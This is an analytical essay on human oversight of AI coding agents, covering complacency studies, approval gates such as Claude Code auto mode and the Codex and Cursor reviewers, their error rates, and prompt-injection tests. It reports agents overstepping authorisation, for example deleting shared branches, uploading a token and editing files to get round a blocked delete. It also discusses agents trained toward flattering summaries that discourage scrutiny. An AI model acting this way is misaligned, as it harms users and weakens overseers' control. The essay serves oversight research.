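The best objection to the complacency experiments came from Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000. A person with several things to watch should look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

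The usual definitions of complacency depend on there being a right amount of checking. The one used so far applies only if someone knows how much checking a system's failure rate warrants. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring", which also requires an optimum. Moray and Inagaki also thought the label did harm, because calling operators complacent blames them for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

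A simple formula captures the argument. Suppose an overseer makes $x$ checks per hour and each check costs $k$ in time and effort. Faults arise at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, each missed fault causes a loss $L$, and $m(x)$ is the share of faults that the overseer misses at that rate of checking. The total cost per hour is

$$\lambda L\,m(x) + kx$$

More checking reduces the first term and increases the second. The best rate of checking is the one at which an extra check would reduce the first term by as much as it increases the second. If the system becomes more reliable, $\lambda$ falls, each extra check reduces the first term by less, and the best rate falls too. But $m(x)$ then rises, so an ideal overseer misses a larger *share* of the faults when the system is more reliable, which is the pattern Bagheri and Jamieson found.

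Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer needs one minute to check a command properly, that a proper check always reveals a fault, and that each missed fault takes 30 minutes to repair. Checking saves time overall if more than one command in 30 is faulty. If 40 of 1,000 commands are faulty, the developer should check every command. If the agent improves and only 10 are faulty, checking every command takes more time than it saves, and a developer who approves commands without checking is behaving sensibly. But if a fault would destroy a week's work (about 2,400 minutes), checking saves time even when only one command in 2,000 is faulty. The objection is therefore strong for routine, reversible actions and weak for rare actions that do great damage, unless the overseer can't tell the two apart without checking.

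Bagheri and Jamieson took up the challenge and calculated an optimum for the flight simulator. They let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the number of looks per second at the engine gauges, the aircraft's position and the fuel display. They assumed that a person looks at one display at a time for at least a second, so that

$$x + y + z \le 1$$

The best strategy was the one that minimised the sum of the share of automation failures missed, the share of time the aircraft was off target and the share of time the fuel was outside its limits. To estimate how each share depended on how often people looked, the researchers had people look at one display at a steady pace set by a metronome. With highly reliable automation, the best strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft's position every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. It was almost the same with unreliable automation.

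By this standard, people with constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges too little. Their monitoring got worse over the first three ten-minute blocks but then improved, and by the eighth of the twelve blocks it was comparable to the other groups'. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which should grow with longer exposure to a reliable system. But the group's detection rate stayed below the other groups' even as their monitoring improved. Perhaps they were looking without taking much in, like Bainbridge's operators with their logs. The gap in detection could also be partly noise, since each block had only two failures.

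The calculation doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, though. It scores the *share* of failures missed, so missing both of two failures counts as much as missing all seven of seven. In the earlier formula, this keeps $\lambda L$ fixed when reliability changes, so the best strategy hardly changes. The choice is defensible because the participants had been told that the three tasks were equally important. But if all missed failures were equally bad, people with reliable automation would have had good reason to look less, and some or all of their apparent neglect in the early blocks might disappear. Nobody could have reached the optimum, either, since it assumes that people never look away from the screen, and they had to look at the keyboard.

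The 1993 experiment therefore doesn't prove complacency in the strict sense, because it measured detection but had no standard for how often people should have looked. It still showed that people who were busy with other tasks missed failures they would have caught with nothing else to do. An accident investigator needs to know whether the operator was at fault, but a designer who relies on people to catch failures mainly needs to know how many they will miss.

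The navigation experiment holds up better because it measured how long people took to make decisions after the automation had failed. Even if people check the automation on a perfectly rational schedule, a slow recovery is still slow.

The objection has even less force against skill loss, because the formula treats the overseer's ability as fixed, with $m(x)$ staying the same however little the overseer practises. If Bainbridge is right, each check also keeps the overseer in practice, so someone who cuts back to the rate of checking that is best today will miss more faults at that same rate later. Overseers could make the right decision about every request and still end up unable to do the job. This seems to be the strongest form of Mitchell and colleagues' argument, since it doesn't require anyone to be lazy or careless. How much it matters depends on how quickly the relevant skills fade,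 which the flight simulator studies can't show because they followed people for only two hours.

### From weak approvals to worse agents

Mitchell and colleagues describe a "potential" training loop in which an overseer who is tired or out of touch approves quickly and accepts explanations because they read well. The developer treats those approvals as evidence of good work and trains the next version of the agent on them. The new version produces more of whatever won approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers then have less reason to look closely, and their approvals become even less informative.

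Suppose an agent can describe the same change to a program in two ways. It can write a frank summary, pointing out a script that the overseer should read, or a cheerful one, reporting only that all went well. An alert overseer reads the script in both cases, so the wording doesn't affect the decision. A tired overseer approves the cheerful summary 98% of the time but the frank one only 90%, because the warning sometimes makes them hesitate. Training on the tired overseer's approvals will push the agent towards cheerful summaries.

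The same approvals might also be used to train an intervention model. The tired overseer's approvals would then train the agent to write summaries that discourage questions and train the gate to predict that no question is necessary.

The evidence for the loop comes from chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which flattering models endorsed users' actions more often than other people would, and users preferred and trusted those models more. They also cite an analysis of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, in which users gave favourable ratings to conversations that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. These findings show that people can reward a system for behaviour that harms their judgement. They don't settle whether users' approvals have had the same effect on any coding agent, which depends on how much developers rely on those approvals.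 If a developer also tests whether the code works, the agent has a reason to do good work even when its overseer is too tired to check carefully.

Developers increasingly use feedback from AI models in place of human ratings. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a further loss because it leaves less room for human feedback to correct the system. But it would also weaken their loop, which needs people's approvals to reach the training data, so the two concerns partly conflict. An AI judge trained on careless approvals could still pass their effects on to the system.

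Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for the loop by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. A correlation would not prove that training was responsible, since long sessions might change both the person and the agent. A more direct test would train one series of successive agent versions on approvals from rested people and another on approvals from tired people, give every version the same tasks, and compare how often a fresh reviewer caught planted faults in each series' work.

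### Giving the work back for a while

If people get worse at a task because automation does all of it, one remedy is to let them do some of it themselves. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and said that anyone who found this laughable would have to provide practice on a simulator instead. Psychologists developed a more flexible version called adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes over time. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe it in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* as a proposal to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks.

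Intermittently returning manual control to operators does seem to help them detect failures afterwards. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) treats this as one of the field's benchmark findings, alongside the basic complacency effect and the effect of variable reliability, and reproduces all three with a simple neural network.

There are at least two plausible reasons for the recovery. One is that the person gets more practice. In Bagheri and Jamieson's version of the simulator, ten minutes without automation would give a person all 16 malfunctions to handle instead of two. Each successful detection also rewards the person for looking, a point Bagheri and Jamieson take from earlier vigilance research. The other reason is that someone who has just handled 16 malfunctions knows how often the engine goes wrong, and may rationally decide to watch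 it more closely. For AI agents, developers need to spend time writing code themselves if the benefit comes from practice, but if it comes from information, a regular report of the agent's recent mistakes might work almost as well and take much less of their time.

In either case, switching off the gate for an hour is a poor substitute, because the developer would have a long series of requests to approve while the agent went on doing the work. The developer might learn something about the agent's mistakes but would get little practice at programming. Anthropic's finding that testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts also suggests that the developer's attention would soon fade. Mitchell and colleagues' version is closer to Bainbridge's. They want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI, and to rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. They would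 also have overseers write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that each request gives them some practice.

They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output. If an overseer misses one, the employer can arrange a break, a change of task or retraining. Bagheri and Jamieson wonder whether less reliable automation might sometimes improve monitoring, because it rewards people more often for looking. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failure because operators would stop trusting the system. Planted errors are safer than real unreliability if the system removes them before they do any harm. But they also take up attention, and an overseer who finds several may start to treat each new error as another test.

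These remedies will probably be unpopular with people who want to finish their work. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, which is a reason to be wary of satisfaction scores like those for PlowPilot. But people sometimes prefer to do the work themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

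## The view that a trained classifier should take over routine approval

Mitchell and colleagues want to restore the overseer's attention, while Anthropic wants to rely on it less by having a trained classifier handle most routine approval. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does not predict what the user would click.

The main difference from the approach of Guo and colleagues is that the classifier judges the action itself instead of predicting the overseer's answer. If overseers approve nearly everything, a model that predicts their answers well will too, including dangerous commands. The classifier can be stricter than the person it replaces. But judging whether an action is dangerous gives no grounds to stop for a harmless choice that the user cares about, so the classifier does only part of what Guo and colleagues want.

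### How auto mode decides

Anthropic designed auto mode around incidents from its own offices. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code goes through these steps:

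1. Allow rules let some actions run at once. They cover tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and narrow rules that the user has written, such as one for a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the developer can review them later through version control.
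3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same input again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent has to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if the agent is working without a user interface and nobody is there to ask.

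Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands and requests it is trying to run. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also leaves out the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. Without this information, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

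When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### The first error rates

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
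|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from actions agents really attempted. However, it means only about nine of 52 dangerous actions were missed, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

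In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated a weak sign of consent as covering it. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of something similar on one earlier occasion as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

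The company itself judged auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission requests, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. Whether it should be the default therefore depends on how carefully ordinary users review actions.

### A dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it also reported the experiment with paid testers mentioned earlier. The 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, worked in an environment built for the study and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Each saw one dangerous command, which never ran even if they approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

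The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A model that perfectly predicted these testers' decisions would have let 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands run. This is the best evidence for judging actions instead of predicting approval. The testers would also have been a poor backup for the classifier. They stopped 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so adding their review would have stopped just six more.

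As requests accumulated, the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, while the classifier's stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the timing of the planted command. If it didn't, the testers who reached the command late may have differed from the others in some other way, perhaps by clicking through requests faster.

The study has several weaknesses as a measure of real oversight. Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison, although an outside vendor ran the sessions. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so a careless approval had no consequences for them, and they knew less about the code than a developer knows about their own. A developer protecting a real database would probably do better, but to match the classifier they would have to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands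 as the testers did.

Planting only one command per person avoids the problem of people growing suspicious after the first. But this design can't show whether everyone catches about one such command in seven or a few careful people catch nearly every one they see. In the second case, an employer could keep human review and assign it to the careful people.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a rule that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March suggests that auto mode is far from doing that, but it comes from Anthropic's own staff and an earlier version of the classifier. And because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, the study can't show how people and the classifier compare when the danger depends on what the user meant.

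### Harm in flagged sessions

The August post also compares real sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode. Between May and June 2026, Anthropic took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 is equivalent to deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level tested.

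These percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, and the post doesn't say what share of all sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 1 in 30 auto mode sessions. Then 100,000 sessions of each kind would include 63 with serious unrequested harm under manual approval and 80 under auto mode, which reverses the result. The flag rates could differ in this way because an attempt that the classifier blocked might still cause a flag.

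Users also chose their own mode. Those who chose auto mode may have had safer work, or they may have given the agent longer and riskier tasks, in which case the comparison understates the benefit. The result fits the claim that auto mode prevents harm, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

### When the request leaves the limits unstated

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases. They wrote 128 requests for routine technical chores, such as cancelling old jobs, that often left the exact target unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of these were edits to project files, which skip the classifier by design. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files instead.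 The classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did check and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues describe this as a stress test, and its rates are not estimates for ordinary work. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 tasks to find out why classifiers fail. The automatic reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but didn't say that it was allowed to delete only the user's own files.

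The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the request's limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents redid the tasks with these sentences included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model had not reliably helped.

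These results show a limit of the third view. A classifier can judge whether an action is authorised only if someone has stated what is authorised, and often only the user knows. A permission request gives the user a chance to supply the missing rule, but they may not take it. In the study of user-written permission rules described earlier, people approved about two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked to review under their own rules. Nobody has compared people and classifiers on the same ambiguous actions, so it is unclear which would do better.

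The text of a command also may not show what it will do. A developer might ask an agent to rebuild a project with a standard command, and a script in the project might use that command to delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 such tasks, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Auto mode, running with an OpenAI model as its classifier, allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. A person who read only the command would have been no better able to spot the danger. The researchers then replaced auto mode's check with a system called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container, gives the same classifier model a report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model blocks the command. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, and only 2% of the harmless tasks were blocked.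 Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so the tests ran without network access.

### The reviewers in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, have also replaced most permission requests with a second model. OpenAI's Codex first relies on a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary go to the second model, the reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Under manual approval, the agent would have stopped for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 of them. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue,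 and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Cursor's reviewer can open files in the workspace, because the safety of running a script depends on what the script contains. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the company tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from staff sessions, plus synthetic cases of rarer dangers. The company also repeated cases to look for unstable verdicts, such as an action allowed six times and blocked four times, and usually took these as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

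The table sets these systems beside auto mode. The details on Codex's inputs and limits come from OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of its documentation.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, narrow user rules | Anything the sandbox permits | Actions covered by allow rules or a sandbox |
| What the reviewer can read | User messages and tool calls | Also the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions | The action in context, and files in the workspace |
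| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Not stated |
| Blocks or interruptions | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked | About 1% of reviewed actions blocked | About 4% of reviewed actions blocked; about 7% of chats interrupted |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | Not stated |

Each company wrote its own test, so the miss rates don't show that Codex's reviewer is better. In Yang and colleagues' study, each reviewer judged a different agent's actions, so those results don't rank the products either. The study does show a weakness in Codex's reviewer, which rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Even when the limits were stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually with a remark that the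 action was small or reversible.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to take control of the agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with its reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with permission checks off, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all the resistance. Codex's reviewer made a much bigger difference, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

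Auto mode has spread since these tests. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which was checked against the software on 12 November, adds that sessions started by scripts still begin in manual mode. Auto mode never automatically approves some actions, including commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting critical folders. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and on Claude Sonnet 5 in the version that Yang and colleagues tested, so the 17% miss rate describes an older system.

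### What is left for the overseer

With a reviewer in place, the overseer still chooses the task, sets its limits, judges the result and answers the few requests that remain. Stating the limits may now be the most valuable of these jobs, given how much one added sentence helped in Yang and colleagues' tests. But the researchers took those sentences from the benchmark's answer key, whereas users would have to think of the limits themselves before knowing what the agent would try.

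People may not have time to judge the result. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

It also takes independent judgement, which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, measured in a randomised trial. Fifty professional analysts each did a data analysis with a coding agent. At four points where two approaches were defensible, a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time. Afterwards, more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The agent largely settled the kind of decisions that people are supposed to keep when they hand over routine work, though the analysts weren't missing errors, since neither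 option was wrong.

The remaining requests are the hardest part to assess. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 actions that agents attempt are dangerous (an invented figure). At the March error rates, auto mode would block about 4 of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. If every block went to the overseer, roughly ten out of eleven would be false alarms, and the overseer would probably return to approving out of habit. Sending blocks back to the agent avoids this and leaves the overseer with the cases the agent couldn't resolve.

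How well people handle those cases is unknown. In the August experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked, so passing a blocked command to a person as an ordinary request would achieve little. A request that comes once a week, after a series of blocks, might get much more attention, or the overseer might approve it to get the agent moving again. The vendors report how seldom their agents stop, but none has published how often people then make the right decision. Trębacz and colleagues list user overrides among the things OpenAI monitors but give no figures.

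## Where the attention saved on routine requests goes

A gate that cuts requests from 1,000 to 100 spares the overseer 900 decisions. The overseer might use that time to read the remaining 100 more carefully, to watch what the agent does between requests, or to do something else. In the experiment with three robots and a card game, people turned to the game, as the researchers intended, and the robots still completed more tasks. But anyone could see when a robot had failed, and bad commands can be harder to spot because they can look much like good ones.

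### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study offers some evidence from ordinary work. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic takes the combination as a sign of "active monitoring", which would mean that experienced users have learned when to step in and that they direct the attention they save to where it is needed.

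Alternatively, the experienced group may contain different people doing different work. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Few newcomers will use the tool that much. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that newcomers approved each action partly because that was the default.

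The work also changed over the same period. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%, and the estimated market value of an average session's work rose by 27%.

Turns also differ in length. In the same analysis, a prompt from someone rated a novice at the task led to about five actions, and a prompt from an expert led to about 12. If those figures also held for the new and experienced users in the February study, newcomers would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users once per 133. This is only a rough check because the two studies define experience differently, but it shows that people can interrupt more often per turn while interrupting less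 often per action.

The difficulty is easier to see in a formula. Let $n$ be the number of actions in a turn, $f$ the share that are faulty, $d$ the share of faults the overseer catches, and $u$ the rate of interruptions for other reasons. The interruption rate per turn is then roughly

$$r = nfd + u$$

Anthropic measured $r$, but the dispute is about $d$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of actions are faulty. A newcomer has five actions per turn, catches 40% of faults and interrupts 3% of turns for other reasons, which makes 5% of turns in total. An experienced user has 12 actions per turn, catches 25% of faults and interrupts 6% of turns for other reasons, which makes 9%. Both totals match the published figures, even though the experienced user is the worse overseer. Interruptions for other reasons are common. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, while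 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. More usage data of this kind won't settle the question unless someone also counts the faults that people had a chance to catch.

Among actions taken through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. This goes against the hopeful reading, since one might expect the opposite if people were moving their attention to the hard parts. But complex tasks have more steps, which makes it impractical to supervise each step, and they aren't necessarily dangerous.

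### Which requests people read

Many users have turned off some or all permission requests without waiting for a good gate. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a request. Some of these rules allowed every shell command. Far more allowed any command for a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

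These settings save attention, but they don't separate risky requests from routine ones. A rule that allows all Python commands also allows the most harmful ones. The settings also change the baseline for judging a gate that sends 100 well-chosen requests, because the realistic alternative for many developers is a handful of requests or none.

The users who approve 97% of permission requests reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as evidence that they scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, but the two percentages alone can't establish it, because someone who read both with equal care would produce the same figures if 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests deserved rejection.

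A plan is also easier to engage with because it comes before any work has been done, describes the user's own project in ordinary language, and can often be rejected just by asking for a better one. When Claude Code stops on its own, it is most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops are for approval or confirmation. Users nearly always answer "yes" to permission requests, but they have no such default for a choice between approaches.

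So a request seems worth reading when its answer is in doubt and the overseer knows something that could settle it. A gate can help with the first condition by sending fewer requests whose answers are predictable. An overseer who weighs the tradeoffs as Moray and Inagaki recommend would then read each request more carefully, because it is more likely to contain a fault. Research on visual search suggests that people make some of this adjustment without deciding to.

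### Why rare faults are easier to miss

The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* recounts that the volunteers missed a larger share of the tools and raised fewer false alarms when 2% of images contained a tool than when 50% did. Each image stayed on the screen until the person chose to move on, as a permission request does, unlike the engine gauges in the complacency experiments.

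The effect also appears in experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into a hospital's screening workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, with cancer in half the cases, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during screening.

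The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways besides the number of cancers. For example, the radiologists knew that the second session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Their experiment is still the closest we have to a model for testing overseers of AI agents.

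Much of the effect comes from a shift in people's *criterion*, the amount of evidence they want before they report a target. When targets are rare, a doubtful shape is probably nothing, so people reasonably demand more evidence. When targets are very common, the shift reverses, and people miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms.

### Common among requests, rare everywhere else

A gate makes faults more common in one place and rarer in another. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all actions is faulty, and the gate sends the overseer a share $q$ of the actions and a share $s$ of the faults. The shares of faulty actions among the requests and among everything else are then

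$$p_{\text{requests}} = \frac{\pi s}{q} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{rest}} = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{1-q}$$

If the gate picks out faults better than chance, $s$ is larger than $q$, so $p_{\text{requests}}$ is above $\pi$ and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is below it. In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 actions are faulty, and the gate sends 100 actions, including 20 conspicuous faults. If the requests include none of the 16 inconspicuous faults, the other 900 actions contain those 16 and the 4 conspicuous faults the gate missed. The share of faults is then 20% among the requests and 2.2% among the other actions, compared with 4% overall.

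That example assumed that the overseer's alertness stayed the same. Signal detection theory gives a way to drop the assumption. Imagine that each action gives the overseer an impression of danger, which varies around 0 for harmless actions and around 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer steps in when the impression exceeds a cut-off $c$. If missing a fault is ten times as bad as stopping a harmless action, the best cut-off when a share $p$ of actions is faulty is

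$$c = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{10\,p}$$

As $p$ falls, the cut-off rises. The table shows what follows for the thousand actions.

| What the overseer examines | Share faulty | Faults missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions, no gate | 4% | 29% | 7.5% |
| The 100 requests | 20% | 7% | 29% |
| The other 900 actions | 2.2% | 40% | 4% |

Without a gate, this overseer catches between 28 and 29 of the 40 faults. With a gate, they catch about 19 of the 20 faults among the requests, and another 12 if they also examine all 900 other actions. To catch as many faults as they would without a gate, they would have to examine more than four fifths of those 900, which would save very little attention.

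If a better gate included 30 of the 40 faults in its 100 requests, the overseer would catch nearly 29 without looking at anything else. So in this model, the share of faults that reach the overseer matters more than how the overseer uses the time saved. The fine-tuned model for web agents predicted 8 of 37 interventions. If it did no better with faults, it would send far fewer than 30 of the 40.

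The model favors the overseer without a gate by assuming that this overseer never tires over 1,000 requests. It also assumes that overseers know how common faults are and adjust perfectly, and that all faults are equally hard to see.

### How far this carries over to agents

The adjustment seems to work separately for each kind of target. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target at once and missed the less frequent kind more often. A general loss of alertness would have affected both. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who mostly reviews file deletions may therefore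 become good at catching those without getting any better at catching a data leak.

Telling people what is at stake may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, though a target's frequency mattered more than its reward.

Not every study finds more misses when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. If so, the effect may matter less for a blatant command than for a subtle one. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many misses are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. If that is right, a short window for withdrawing an approval might catch some mistakes. In earlier work, making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect.

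A more serious doubt is that people may miss rare targets more often only when they get feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. When they learned after each display whether they had been right, they missed a larger share of targets in the 20% condition, as usual. Without feedback, misses did not reliably rise in that condition, but false alarms did. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets and become readier to report one.

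Radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, even though they get only partial feedback at best. Overseers may likewise miss more faults when faults are rare, although they might instead stop more harmless actions, because they often don't learn whether an action they approved was harmful. The testers who refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones also fit the radiologists' pattern, but tiredness would explain their behavior equally well. Finding a shape in a picture is also quite different from understanding what a command will do. The prediction that a gate improves detection among requests and weakens it elsewhere is therefore reasonable, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to support a safety case.

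### What the request itself reveals

With a selective gate, the arrival of a request signals that the system was unsure. Whether people use that signal well depends on what else they see.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI system had *deferred* on all 80 photographs, meaning that it was too uncertain about them and passed them to a person. Participants did not know that this was true of every photograph. For each one, they saw no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's guess, or both the message and the guess.

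People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that people expected a hard case and concentrated more, but they didn't record how long people took. Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy overall. On photographs the AI got wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance.

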